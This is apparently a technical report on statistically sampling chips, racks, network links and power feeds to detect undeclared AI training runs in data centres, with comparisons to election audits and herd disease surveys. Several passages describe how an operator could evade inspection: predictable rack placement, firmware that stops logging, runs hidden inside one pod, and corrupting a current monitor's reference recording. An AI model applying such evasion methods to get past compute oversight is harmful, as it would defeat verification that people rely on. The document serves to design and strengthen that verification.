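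| Ten readings | Run fills one pod | Run on 100 consecutive racks, half in each of two pods | Run on the first ten racks of every pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random chips | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| One random chip from each pod | 100% | 75% | 65% |
| One chip from every hundredth rack | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An operator who learned the interval could choose such a placement deliberately, but it could also arise unintentionally, for example if the newest racks stood at the start of each pod. Several random starts help only a little. With three, the inspector makes 30 readings and finds the matched run 27% of the time, while reading 30 chips chosen at random would find it 96% of the time.

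Systematic sampling is attractive mainly because it needs only one random number, but random numbers are easy to produce. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (Rivest, 2018) describes how election auditors can roll ten-sided dice in public and use the result as a seed, which a standard hash function turns into as many numbers as the sample needs. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the selection. Rivest stresses that auditors should roll the dice only after officials have published the initial election data, so that a cheater cannot know in advance which data the auditors will check. Inspectors could likewise roll dice after the operator has handed over its inventory, then use the seed to draw a separate random rack in each pod.

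### When whole racks are worth reading

If every chip in a rack took part in the run and holds evidence of it, reading more than one is wasted effort, even if the rack was hard to reach. Extra readings save work only when some chips in a rack may hold evidence while others don't, and opening a rack takes much more work than reading a chip.

If the hidden run used 64 chips per rack, as Reflection does, an inspector who read one chip per rack would need to visit 29 racks for 95% detection, since a tenth of all chips are in the run. An inspector who read every chip in each rack would detect the run in any of its 113 racks and would need to visit only 25. Reading every chip saves four rack visits but adds 1,771 readings, so it reduces the total work only if opening a rack takes more work than about 440 readings.

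If inspectors could read each chip in a minute through a connection to the rack, reading whole racks would save time only when opening a rack took more than seven hours of work. Opening a rack could take that long if the operator had to shut it down, clear the area of confidential equipment and bring in an escort for each visit. If inspectors could read all 72 chips at once with no more work than reading one, they would have no reason to read fewer.

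Drawing racks first also lets inspectors sample single chips across the facility without a complete list of chips. They need only a list of racks, which they can count as they walk the aisles, and can then pick a slot at random in each rack they draw. If all racks are the same size, every chip has the same chance of selection.

### Election audits by batch and by ballot

There appears to be no published comparison of rack sampling with chip sampling for AI hardware. Existing proposals, such as Shavit's, sample single chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors also name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, but to check for tampering.

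Election auditors, however, have studied the same choice in detail. After machines count the paper ballots, auditors check the result by examining a random sample by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, the chance of confirming a wrong winner cannot exceed a limit set in advance, often 5%. Auditors can draw single ballots from across a state, or draw whole batches, such as all the ballots from one precinct (a small voting district), and count every ballot in them.

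The arithmetic of finding a hidden run is closely related to that of auditing an election. *Machine-Assisted Election Auditing*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, gives a formula for how many ballots auditors must draw to find at least one that a machine recorded wrongly, if there are enough such ballots to change the winner. With chips in place of ballots, this is the exact version of the formula for chip sampling, and it gives 29 chips for the example facility.

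| Contest | Ballots to examine by batch | Ballots to examine singly | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, US Senate, 2006 | 1,141,900 | 2,337 | 489 | Calandrino and colleagues |
| New Jersey, statewide race | Over 150,000 | 4,599 | Over 32 | Calandrino and colleagues |
| California, president, 2020 | 26,700 | 70 | 381 | Stark |
| Georgia, secretary of state, 2022 | 103,300 | 700–1,380 | 75–148 | Stark |
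| Connecticut, race with a 1% margin | Over 500,000 | About 1,200 | Over 400 | Fuller and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable because the Virginia and New Jersey figures are for 99% confidence, the others are for a 5% risk limit, and the margins differ. All are calculated sample sizes. Within each row, both plans give auditors the same assurance, but drawing batches always takes many times more ballots.

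Because the margin in the Virginia race was only 0.39%, auditors working by precinct would have had to count nearly half of the 2.4 million ballots. Calandrino and colleagues also assumed that nobody could switch more than 10% of a precinct's votes without arousing suspicion. This favours the precinct audit because a cheater must spread the fraud over more precincts, which makes auditors more likely to find it. Across the seven closest state and federal contests they examined, an audit by precinct needed an average of 177,849 ballots, compared with 437 for an audit by single ballots.

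The figures for Georgia and California come from Stark (2023), *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*. Georgia audited its 2022 contest by batch, and officials examined more than 231,000 ballot sheets, over twice as many as Stark calculates an efficient batch method would have needed. He disputes the state's claim that this was a risk-limiting audit. His figures for single ballots assume that the reported results were right, and auditors would have to examine more ballots if the results were wrong.

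Rivest explains that the gap arises because the number of units auditors need to draw hardly depends on how large the units are. Auditors who need 200 ballots would need roughly 200 precincts, and counting 200 precincts is far more work. Similarly, the example facility requires a sample of 29 whether the units are chips, trays or racks.

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives formulas for how many ballots election auditors need to check. When auditors compare single ballots with the machine's record of each one, the number grows in proportion to log(1/α)/μ, where α is the risk limit and μ is the winner's margin. When they compare whole batches, it grows in proportion to B × log(1/α)/μ, where B is the average batch size, weighted toward larger batches. Similarly, inspectors sampling single chips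 need to read 3/p of them, since log(1/0.05) is about 3. If they read whole racks of 72 chips, they need to read 72 times as many chips.

In real elections, auditing by batch doesn't always multiply the work by the full batch size. Georgia averaged about 300 ballot sheets per batch and California about 830, but auditing by batch multiplied the work by at most 148 in Georgia and 381 in California. One reason is that a precinct's ballots are not all alike, so auditors learn more from counting all of them than from looking at one. When a single job fills a rack, the chips don't vary in this way, so inspectors who read the whole rack do 72 times the work of sampling single chips.

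### Why election officials still use batches

Officials often choose batches because single ballots are hard to find. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) recommends batch audits where fetching random batches is easier than fetching random ballots, but notes that batch audits usually require checking more ballots. Many polling-place machines mix up the ballots to protect voters' privacy. Fuller and colleagues explain that even if each ballot has a printed number, finding a particular one means reading, on average, half the numbers in its batch.

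Chips don't present this difficulty, because they stay in fixed slots that the operator's inventory lists. Even if the inventory is unreliable, inspectors can pick slots at random instead of searching for particular chips. Fuller and colleagues propose the equivalent for elections, in which auditors take a random ballot from a batch, read its number and compare the ballot with the machine's record of it. The auditors must also check for duplicate numbers, because a cheater could give several ballots the same number and leave false records whose numbers appear on no real ballot. Inspectors who pick slots at random would need a similar check for chips that report the same serial number.

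Batches don't reduce the number of containers that auditors must open, either. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) rates both single-ballot comparison and batch comparison as needing "relatively few containers". In the example facility, inspectors open about 29 racks whether they read one chip in each or all 72.

Listing the items to sample from can take more work than checking the sample. Election auditors need to know how many ballots are in each batch before they sample, and they can't rely on the voting machines for these numbers, so they usually count every batch by hand. In the model that Fuller and colleagues use for large states with moderate margins, this counting takes 95–99% of the total audit time. For California at a 3% margin, they estimate that auditors could finish a single-ballot comparison audit about 438 times faster by weighing or measuring the stacks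 and then counting only a random sample of batches exactly. Chips in a data centre with uniform racks are easier to list, because inspectors can count the racks and check the number of chips in a few of them.

Election auditors also use strata. In a 2018 pilot audit in Kalamazoo, Michigan, which Stark reanalyses, the machines had kept a usable record of each ballot for only one group of 5,294. Auditors drew eight ballots from that group and 32 from the other 22,372, roughly in proportion to the groups' sizes.

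In Stark's own method, auditors draw single ballots and compare each with its precinct's average, calculated from the reported totals. If a precinct reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, he treats every ballot in it as if the machine had recorded a net 0.8 of a vote for Alice. He tests this on an invented contest with 20,000 ballots and a 5% margin, in which half the ballots have individual records and the rest come from ten precincts of 1,000. Auditors who counted whole precincts would examine about 7,250 ballots, while his method needs about 800. If each precinct votes 990 to 10 instead, so that its ballots are nearly all alike, counting whole precincts takes about 5,300 ballots and his method takes 170.

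## How many chips should be examined in a rack, and what follows a hit?

Reading one chip per rack is enough only if nearly every chip in the run still holds evidence of it. If few chips do, inspectors should read many in each rack they open. A hit, meaning a chip with evidence of an undeclared job, proves that the job existed but not that it was large, so inspectors need more readings to measure the job than to find it.

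### How likely a chip is to hold evidence

In Shavit's scheme, a chip that took part in a run holds evidence only if its firmware took a snapshot of the weights during the run. Snapshots come at random moments, f times a day on average. At one every ten days, a chip takes three in 30 days on average, but some chips take five or six and a few take none. For independent events at a steady rate, the chance of none in T days is e^(−fT), where e is about 2.718. The record probability is therefore

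q = 1 − e^(−fT)

With f = 0.1 and T = 30, q is 95%. With one snapshot every 1,000 days (f = 0.001), q is only 3%.

Rule-makers have a reason to keep f low. Shavit warns that the other chips in a run may have to wait while a snapshot freezes one of them. At f = 0.1, a run on 7,200 chips would take 720 snapshots a day, or one every two minutes. If each snapshot froze the whole run for a second, the run would lose 0.8% of its time.

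His full equation for the sample size, with some of the letters changed, is

s = log(1 − D) / log(1 − (H / (a × L × C)) × (1 − e^(−fT))) × T / L

Here, s is the number of chips to read at each inspection, and D is the detection probability. H is the computation in the part of the run beyond the threshold, and L is the number of days that part lasts. C is the number of chips the operator owns, and a is the number of operations each chip does per day. T is now the number of days between inspections.

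The smallest number of chips that can finish the work in L days is H / (a × L), and dividing it by C gives p, the share of the operator's chips that the run uses. The equation is therefore the simple sampling formula with p × q in place of p. The final factor, T / L, divides the readings among the inspections during the run.

This gives the 243 readings a year for a run the size of GPT-3. Training a model that size in a year takes about ten NVIDIA H100 chips, or 1% of the operator's 1,000, so with q at 95%, p × q is about 0.95%. The equation uses T in the snapshot term even when the run lasts longer than T. This is cautious because snapshots stay on the chip, so later inspections have a better chance of finding one.

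Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an operator avoid detection. In the example facility, suppose inspectors read 30 random chips a month and q is 95% after one month. They have a 95% chance of finding a month-long run on 7,200 chips. If the operator instead used 3,600 chips for two months, inspectors would sample twice and again have a 95% chance of finding the run. Shavit finds that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the detection probability by less than 5%.

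Using more chips for less time doesn't help the operator either. Each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot, but the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips. If the operator uses 14,400 chips for 15 days, q falls to 78%, but the chance of detection rises to 99.4%.

### When few chips hold evidence

At q = 95%, inspectors need to examine 30 chips for 95% detection in the example facility, only one more than if no records were missing. At q = 3%, they need to examine about 1,013, spread across about 640 of the 1,000 racks.

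Reading several chips in each rack reduces the number of racks an inspector needs to sample. If the run used every chip in a rack, reading m of them finds evidence with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q is the chance of finding evidence on a single chip. For a full rack of 72 chips at q = 3%, that is 88%. Multiplying this probability by p, the share of racks in the run, gives the chance that a randomly drawn rack yields a hit. The sampling formula then uses that chance to give the number of racks to sample.

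| Plan at q = 3% | Chance of evidence in a rack that the run used | Racks opened | Chips read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chips from the whole facility | Does not apply | About 640 | 1,013 |
| 4 chips per rack | 11% | 264 | 1,056 |
| 36 chips per rack | 66% | 44 | 1,584 |
| All 72 chips | 88% | 33 | 2,376 |

As before, the formula slightly overstates the need: the exact calculation gives 32 whole racks.

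Reading every chip in a rack still takes more than twice as many readings as reading one chip per rack, but it cuts the number of racks sampled by about 95%. When every chip held evidence, reading whole racks took 72 times as many readings and did not reduce the number of racks. The design effect of reading whole racks falls from 72 to about 3 because readings from the same rack no longer all match.

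### The best number of chips per rack

How many chips to read depends on what it costs to open a rack. Let A be the cost of access to a rack and c the cost of reading one chip. For 95% detection, inspectors need about 3 / (p × S) racks, where S = 1 − (1 − q)^m is the chance of finding evidence in a rack that the run used. Each rack costs A + m × c, so the total cost is about 3 × (A + m × c) / (p × S). The cheapest plan is the one with the largest value of

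(1 − (1 − q)^m) / (A + m × c)

The share p doesn't appear in this expression, so inspectors can choose m without knowing how large the run is.

Reading one more chip increases the top of the fraction by q(1 − q)^m and the bottom by c. It pays if the top grows by a larger proportion than the bottom, which happens when

A / c > ((1 − q)^(−m) − 1) / q − m

For a second chip, m is 1 and the right-hand side simplifies to q / (1 − q). At q = 95%, this is 19, so a second chip is worthwhile only if access costs more than 19 times as much as reading a chip. A third is worthwhile only if access costs more than about 420 times as much. At q = 3%, a second chip is worthwhile if access costs more than 3% as much as reading a chip, which it almost certainly does.

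The table shows the best number of chips per rack if reading a chip takes one minute.

| Record probability | Average time between snapshots | Access takes 10 minutes | Access takes 1 hour | Access takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 days | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 43 days | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 20% | 134 days | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| 3% | 1,000 days | 23 | 48 | All 72 |

Reading slightly more or fewer chips per rack than the best number adds little time. If opening each rack takes an hour and q is 3%, reading 48 chips in each of 38 racks takes about 68 hours, and reading every chip in 33 racks takes about 73. Reading only one chip per rack would take about 660 hours, nearly all of it spent opening racks.

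Misjudging q has a much larger effect. If inspectors expect q to be 95% and read two chips in each of 29 racks, but q is really 3%, they have only a 16% chance of finding the run. Reading all 72 chips in each of those racks would raise the chance to 93%, but would take 64 hours of work instead of 30. Nobody has measured q in a working facility, so inspectors should probably start with more chips per rack than the table suggests. They could estimate q by counting how many chips hold a snapshot of a large job that the operator has declared, though the operator might tamper only with the records of undeclared jobs.

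### Tampering with a whole rack

Examining more chips in a rack helps only if one chip can hold evidence that its neighbour lacks. This is true when each chip takes snapshots at random times, independently of the others. It often wouldn't be true of tampering, because an operator who replaced the firmware would probably do so across a whole rack or job.

Suppose half of the run's chips hold evidence. If those chips are scattered at random, reading four chips per rack instead of one reduces the number of racks needed for a 95% chance of detection from 59 to 31. If instead half of the run's racks have evidence on every chip and the other half have none, inspectors need 59 racks however many chips they read in each. They could then improve detection only by sampling more racks or by using separate evidence about the whole rack, such as a record of its power use.

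Shavit describes two kinds of tampering that could affect every chip in a run. An operator could run old firmware that doesn't log anything and update it shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit suggests that chips confirm remotely, well before the inspection, that they have the new firmware. A chipmaker could also cooperate with the operator and build in a way to switch off logging. If switching it off left no trace, q would be zero and no sample of chip logs would reveal the run. But if inspectors can recognise a tampered chip, it counts as a hit.

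### How vets sample herds

Vets face almost the same problem when they test whether a region is free of an animal disease. Infected animals tend to be concentrated in a few herds, so vets draw a sample of herds and test some animals in each. Many still use formulas that Cameron and Baldock published in 1998.

| Animal-disease survey | Chip inspection |
|---|---|
| Animal | Chip |
| Herd | Rack |
| Share of herds infected | Share of racks in the run (p) |
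| Chance that an animal in an infected herd tests positive | Record probability (q) |
| Chance of a positive test in an infected herd (herd sensitivity) | Chance of evidence in a rack that the run used |

Kopacka's *FFD*, a guide to software for planning these surveys, explains the method, which treats the testing of a herd as a single test that sometimes misses the disease. In one example, the region has 15,000 herds, and the survey must detect a disease that infects 0.2% of herds and 20% of the animals in each infected herd. The laboratory test detects 90% of infected animals. If the planner accepts a 70% chance of detecting the disease in an infected herd, vets test at most seven animals per herd and need to visit 2,036 herds. A higher percentage would mean testing more animals per herd but visiting fewer herds, and a lower one would do the reverse. Kopacka suggests choosing the percentage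 on economic grounds.

In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues (2025) planned how to look for further cases within 20 km of a first one. Midges spread the virus between cattle and sheep. The researchers assumed that early in an outbreak the virus would infect 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in each infected herd. For 95% confidence, their plan tests nine animals in each of 62 herds. They chose the number of animals to keep farm visits few.

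The rack formula gives the same numbers. The test detects 99% of infected animals, so a random animal from an infected herd tests positive 29.7% of the time. The chance that nine animals from that herd all test negative is 0.703^9, or 4%, so testing nine meets the plan's target of a 95% chance of detecting each infected herd. If 5% of herds are infected and herd sensitivity is 95%, the formula gives a sample of 62 herds. If 30% of herds were infected, nine herds would be enough.

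The plan tests 558 animals. If vets sampled animals individually from the whole zone, they would need to test only about 201, but they would have to visit nearly as many farms. By the cost rule for racks, testing nine animals per herd is cheapest if visiting a farm costs between 45 and 68 times as much as testing an animal.

Casey-Bryars and colleagues also simulated the survey 100 times in each of 862 possible zones, using real lists of herds. With 5% of herds infected, typically 5% of a zone's simulated samples contained no infected herd. Testing more animals in the chosen herds could not have found the disease in those cases, just as examining more chips in each rack doesn't help if none of the sampled racks belongs to the run.

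Planners test fewer animals per group when a disease is more common. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* (Suresh, Ashwini and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formulas to 14 diseases in India, with villages in place of herds. The plan has 34,975 samples from 2,018 villages. It takes 21–25 samples per village for Q fever, which has an estimated prevalence of 10%, and 9–10 for swine influenza, at 30%.

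Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, offers a calculator that finds the cheapest sampling plan from the cost per group and the cost per animal. *A Cross-Sectional, Population-Based, Seroepidemiological Study of Rift Valley Fever in Cameroonian Cattle* assumed that reaching a herd cost 12 times as much as sampling an animal, and set a target of 15 cattle in each of 88 herds. That survey aimed to estimate how common the disease was, so its best number of animals per herd may differ from the best number for detection.

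Small herds limit what extra tests can achieve. *On the surveillance for animal diseases in small herds* (Greiner and Dekker, 2005) defines a herd as small if it would be expected to have fewer than two infected animals. At q = 3%, an NVL72 rack would have about two chips with evidence, but an eight-chip server would have only 0.24 on average. Reading all eight chips would find evidence 21% of the time, so inspectors would have to open many more servers.

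False positives can make a survey much larger. The manual for epiR, the software that the Irish researchers used, gives an example in which 5% of herds have brucellosis, a cattle disease. If the test never gives a false positive, 66 herds are enough. If 2% of healthy herds test positive, the survey needs 221 herds, and vets can conclude that the disease is present only if at least eight test positive. Vets usually avoid the larger survey by retesting the positives. Inspectors can likewise check a hit against the operator's training transcript, so one hit is enough to start an investigation.

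Unlike a virus spreading among herds, an operator can choose its racks to avoid inspectors and try to erase the evidence. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the past as vets do when they use earlier outbreaks to get some idea of how a virus spreads.

### What one hit shows

A single weight shard doesn't show how large the job was, so a chip with a snapshot hash could have belonged to a 7,200-chip run or to a small experiment in one rack.

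Inspectors can normally determine the run's size from the training transcript, but the operator might refuse to supply it, or supply one for a much smaller run. The inspectors would then want to estimate the size themselves.

Under Shavit's scheme, operators regularly report the hashes their chips have logged, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. Inspectors can therefore recognise a hit on the spot if a chip holds a hash that the operator never reported. If the operator reported the hash with a false transcript, inspectors learn of it only when they check the transcript.

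To estimate the size of a job, inspectors need to know which of the sampled chips worked on it. Hashes from chips on the same job won't match, because the chips hold different shards and take snapshots at different times. Inspectors could group the hashes by the transcripts the operator supplies, or by a job number if the firmware recorded one. If they have neither, they can treat all unreported hashes as one job, which overestimates the job's size if there were several.

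Suppose k of the s sampled chips hold records of the same job. The share k / s estimates p × q, so the number of chips in the job is about

C × k / (s × q)

The table applies this to the example facility with q at 95%. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

| Chips sampled | Chips with matching records | Estimated chips in the job | 95% confidence interval |
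|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 2,600 | 70 to 13,500 |
| 29 | 3 | 7,800 | 1,700 to 20,700 |
| 300 | 30 | 7,600 | 5,200 to 10,600 |

One hit among 29 chips could therefore come from a job that filled a single rack or from one that used almost a fifth of the facility. Estimating the size of a 7,200-chip run to within 20% would take about 915 readings, about 30 times as many as detecting it.

A compute threshold also depends on how long the chips worked. Inspectors can estimate this from the number of snapshots, since each chip takes an average of f snapshots a day. Suppose the 300 sampled chips hold 90 snapshots from the run. At f = 0.1, those represent 900 chip-days of work. The facility has 240 times as many chips as the sample, so the estimate for the whole facility is 216,000 chip-days, equivalent to 7,200 chips working for 30 days. The error is about 40% in either direction.

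Shavit assumes an H100 chip performs 10^15 operations a second, so 216,000 chip-days come to about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The error gives a range of 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^25. Inspectors could be fairly confident that such a run was larger than 10^24 operations, but not that it exceeded 2 × 10^25. Chips rarely work at full speed during training, so the real total would be lower.

### Following the network outward

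Random sampling is a slow way to measure a job because most of the extra readings fall on chips outside it. After a hit, inspectors could examine nearby chips instead. Thompson (1989) describes this method in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*. The surveyor starts with a random sample and, whenever a sampled item meets some condition, such as a map square containing a rare bird, also examines its neighbours. If any of those meet the condition, the surveyor examines their neighbours too, and stops when no new ones do. In Thompson's illustration, a first sample of 10 squares grows to 45.

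Neighbours can be defined by connections as well as by physical distance. Thompson mentions tracing the sexual partners of people with an infection. For chips, neighbours could be racks that share network switches, because schedulers tend to place a large job on those racks.

Suppose the run fills one pod of the example facility and, after a hit, inspectors read one chip in each of the pod's other 99 racks. With q at 95%, about 94 of those chips would hold evidence. Allowing for the missing records, inspectors would estimate the run at 7,200 chips, give or take about 330. This takes 99 extra readings, compared with the 915 that random sampling needs for a much rougher estimate.

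Checking racks one at a time along a row is less reliable, because the search stops at the first rack where the inspector finds no evidence. With one chip per rack and q at 95%, the search would cover only 19 racks on average in each direction. Reading two chips per rack would raise this to about 400, more than any row is likely to contain. A second chip per rack can therefore be worth reading after a hit even if it was not before.

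Adaptive sampling can't help inspectors find the run in the first place, because it does nothing until the first sample contains a hit. It can also measure a facility less precisely than random sampling with the same number of readings. Thompson shows that its advantage depends on how much measurements vary within each group of neighbouring items that meet the condition. In one of his examples, animals or mineral deposits are concentrated in 9 of 400 squares, with very different numbers in each. In that example, adaptive sampling was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling.

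Chip sampling is more like another of his examples, which records only whether each square contains anything. All the squares in a group then have the same value, so examining more of them adds less information. When the first sample was small, the variance of the adaptive estimate was up to 1.9 times that of a simple random sample of the same final size. The variances were equal when the first sample had about 50 of the 400 squares, and adaptive sampling had the lower variance when the first sample was larger.

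Whether following up hits gives a better estimate than random sampling depends on the size and shape of the groups. Suppose all of the run's chips hold evidence, and inspectors at the example facility read one chip in each of 29 random racks, then one in every rack of any pod with a hit. If the run fills one pod, their estimate of the facility's total has 28% less variance than an estimate from a random sample of as many racks as they read on average across both stages. If the run uses only ten racks in one pod, the variance is about 66% higher than with the random sample, because the first stage usually misses such a small run, and when it finds the run, most of the follow-up readings are from racks the run doesn't use.

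These comparisons understate the value of following a hit. They measure how well a method estimates the total for the whole facility, including runs that the first sample missed, while an inspector with a hit mainly wants to know the size of that one run. Opening more racks in a pod where inspectors are already working may also take less effort than opening racks elsewhere. Thompson notes that adaptive sampling has an advantage when neighbouring items are easier to sample.

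Inspectors can't know in advance how large the final sample will be. If the operator had placed the run in ten racks of every pod, following each hit could eventually lead them to all 1,000 racks. *Adaptive rectangular sampling* describes several ways to limit the sample, such as setting a maximum size or stopping after a fixed number of steps from the first hit, though the fixed-step method gives a biased estimate.

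In another variant, surveyors draw a fixed number of extra random items from the same group for each hit, instead of following neighbours. Inspectors could read ten more random chips in the pod for each hit. If the run filled the pod, nine or ten of them would usually hold evidence. If none of the ten did, inspectors could be 95% confident that the run used no more than about 27% of the pod. They would need to know which racks belong to the pod, but not how those racks connect.

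## Can network links and power feeds be sampled instead of chips?

Inspectors can find evidence of a training run in the network and power cables its chips share, as well as on the chips. The chips exchange data over the network, and their power use rises and falls together with each training step. A sensor on a network link or power feed can therefore cover many chips, and inspectors don't have to trust the chips' own logs. But the sensor can only record a run in progress, so inspectors have to install it beforehand.

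### Sampling the traffic between pods

A network tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, it can be just a splitter, a passive component that diverts 5% or 10% of the light into a second fibre. The main signal loses a little strength but arrives without extra delay.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) works out how to use splitters inside a data centre. Its example is a unit of 256 NVIDIA chips whose links to other units can carry about 205 terabits a second. Recording all of that traffic would take far too much storage, and tapping only some of the links would let the operator use the others. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only one link at a time. An optical switch moves the recorder from fibre to fibre at random, so the operator can't predict which link will be recorded next.

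The recorder captures a short stretch of data and the time. In a training run, the data is usually part of a tensor, a large array of numbers such as gradients. The operator attaches a small label to each transfer, giving its job, layer and training step. To check a capture, inspectors find the declared job named in the label and re-run the part that should have produced those numbers. Two different computations almost never produce the same tensor, so a capture from an undeclared run would match nothing the operator had declared.

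Hashes work for snapshots but may not work here, because re-running a calculation can change the last digits of the result, and even a tiny change gives a completely different hash. Cankaya suggests the taps could store the sampled tensors instead.

The formula for sampling chips still applies, with captures in place of chips. If 10% of the captured traffic came from a hidden run, checking 29 captures would give a 95% chance of finding it. But a run's share of the traffic can differ greatly from its share of the chips. A training job that spans several pods exchanges gradients between them at every step, while many inference services fit inside one pod. A run on a tenth of the chips could therefore produce most of the traffic between pods, or none if it fits inside one pod.

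Cankaya estimates that tapping 256 fibres in the 256-chip unit would cost roughly $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. This includes $10,000–15,000 for a suitable optical switch and about $5,000 for the processor that handles the captured data. Inspectors would capture about 0.01% of the traffic with this equipment. At the same cost per chip, taps for the example facility's 72,000 chips would cost about $7 million.

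These estimates exist only on paper, and nobody has tried the system at full scale. Cankaya lists building a working pilot among the next steps and leaves open whether the diverted light would be strong enough to read without amplification. The splitters could also make the network less reliable. Meta's published measurements from its own data centres show that some links have little light to spare, so even a 10% loss would make failures more common.

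### Traffic that never reaches a tap

If the hidden run in the example facility fills exactly one pod, none of its traffic crosses the links between pods, so inspectors could record those links for the whole run and capture nothing from it. The network level at which they place the taps therefore determines the smallest run they are guaranteed a chance of finding.

| Position of the taps | Smallest run that has to cross them |
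|---|---|
| Between NVL72 racks | 73 chips |
| Between Cankaya's 256-chip units | 257 chips |
| Between the example facility's pods | 7,201 chips |
| Between Google's Ironwood TPU pods | 9,217 chips |

A smaller run also crosses a tapped link if the operator splits it across groups. At 64 chips per rack, the example run would need 13 racks in a second pod, and the two parts would have to exchange data over the tapped links.

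The largest blind spot is in Google's TPU pods. Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside a pod of more than 9,000 chips without its traffic crossing a tap. A run the size of Reflection's pretraining, which used 6,144 chips, would fit. Adding splitters inside the pod is difficult because each fibre carries light in both directions, and the optical switches already use up much of the light that a splitter would need.

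Inside an NVL72 rack, the fast links between chips are copper, so a splitter can't tap them. A tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and resend it. One option is to modify the rack's switch chips to copy some of the traffic to the inspectors, but only the manufacturer can do this. Another is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and resends it, but this adds about 60 nanoseconds at each hop. Cankaya expects it to be at least a year before anyone could manufacture the equipment for either method. As scale-up domains grow, more of a run's traffic will stay on copper.

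Baker and colleagues also think tapping single chips would be very difficult. The slower links between servers are easier to modify, but inspectors learn less from them.

Runs that stay inside a pod still have to load training data and save their weights. Taps on the links to storage would record which data and models the chips load and when they save weights. Cankaya estimates that hashing all of this traffic would cost less than 1% of the facility's price.

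Monitoring the link to the outside world costs even less. A 256-chip unit serving a language model to customers sends less than one gigabit a second. Even if traffic were 100 times the expected amount, equipment for a site of 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the site's price. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a tap for this link alone, mainly for customers' inference traffic, and suggests adding internal taps as another layer.

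### Finding a job from its traffic pattern

Inspectors might be able to tell which chips work together without reading the contents of the traffic. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run on a commercial training platform since October 2024. It uses the switches' records of each transfer's time, size, source and destination.

The system starts with every chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever their chips exchange data. Traffic inside a server doesn't reach the switches, so one job can still appear as several groups. The system then merges any groups that use exactly the same servers. It also distinguishes pipeline messages, which are all the same size, from gradient exchanges, which come in several sizes.

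Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to identify every training job and how each one divided its model. But the platform's owner ran this system to diagnose slow jobs, using its own switches. Inspectors would need trustworthy records from all the switches, but Cankaya's recorder captures one link at a time.

The size of a job is also weak evidence on its own. Scher and Thiergart think relying on it is unlikely to work between rival states, because an operator that controls the whole facility can divide a large job into several that look small. For chips declared as inference-only, they mention the possibility of a network that lets data flow from a model's early layers to its later ones but not back. Training needs the return path to carry gradients. This restriction would probably require custom network equipment, and they don't know how easily an operator could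 get around it.

### Measuring the current to one chip

Inspectors can also look for signs of training in the current supplied to a chip. Each training step ends with a weight update, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory and has no equivalent in inference. The current changes in a characteristic way during the update.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They used some of the recordings to train a classifier to distinguish AI training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on AI models that were not in those recordings. It was less reliable when they disguised AI training in ways those recordings did not include.

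A second study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), needed no examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a one-class model, which learns what declared work looks like and flags everything else. Declared work here meant generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. The model scores how unusual each five-second window is. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

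| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of training flagged, including disguised training | At least 99.9% |
| Episodes of training hidden among inference | All 188 detected |
| Median delay before the alarm | 3.0 seconds |
| False alarms while the chip was idle | 1 in 8.35 hours |
| False alarms while it generated text | None in about half an hour |

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these results. The last two rows together give one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The half hour it spent generating text produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour during text generation.

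Even one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large facility. Inspectors would receive about 8,200 false alarms an hour if every chip in the example facility had a probe, and about 79 a day if only 29 chips did. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that it was used for training. During undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time.

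If inspectors fitted probes to only 29 chips, the operator could see them and use other chips for the run. To keep the sample random, inspectors would need to put a probe on every chip and secretly choose which to read, as Cankaya proposes for links.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method requires inspectors to have good recordings of the declared work. If they forget to record one kind of work, they will usually find out quickly. When the reference contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

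A corrupt reference can fail without warning. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the model no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. An operator might cause this deliberately by training while inspectors record the reference.

Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but an easy test would not be enough. With those 18 windows added, the model still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends tests that resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would, and recordings that inspectors witness from start to finish. The recordings should also cover several days, since a monitor using a short reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared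 work on other days.

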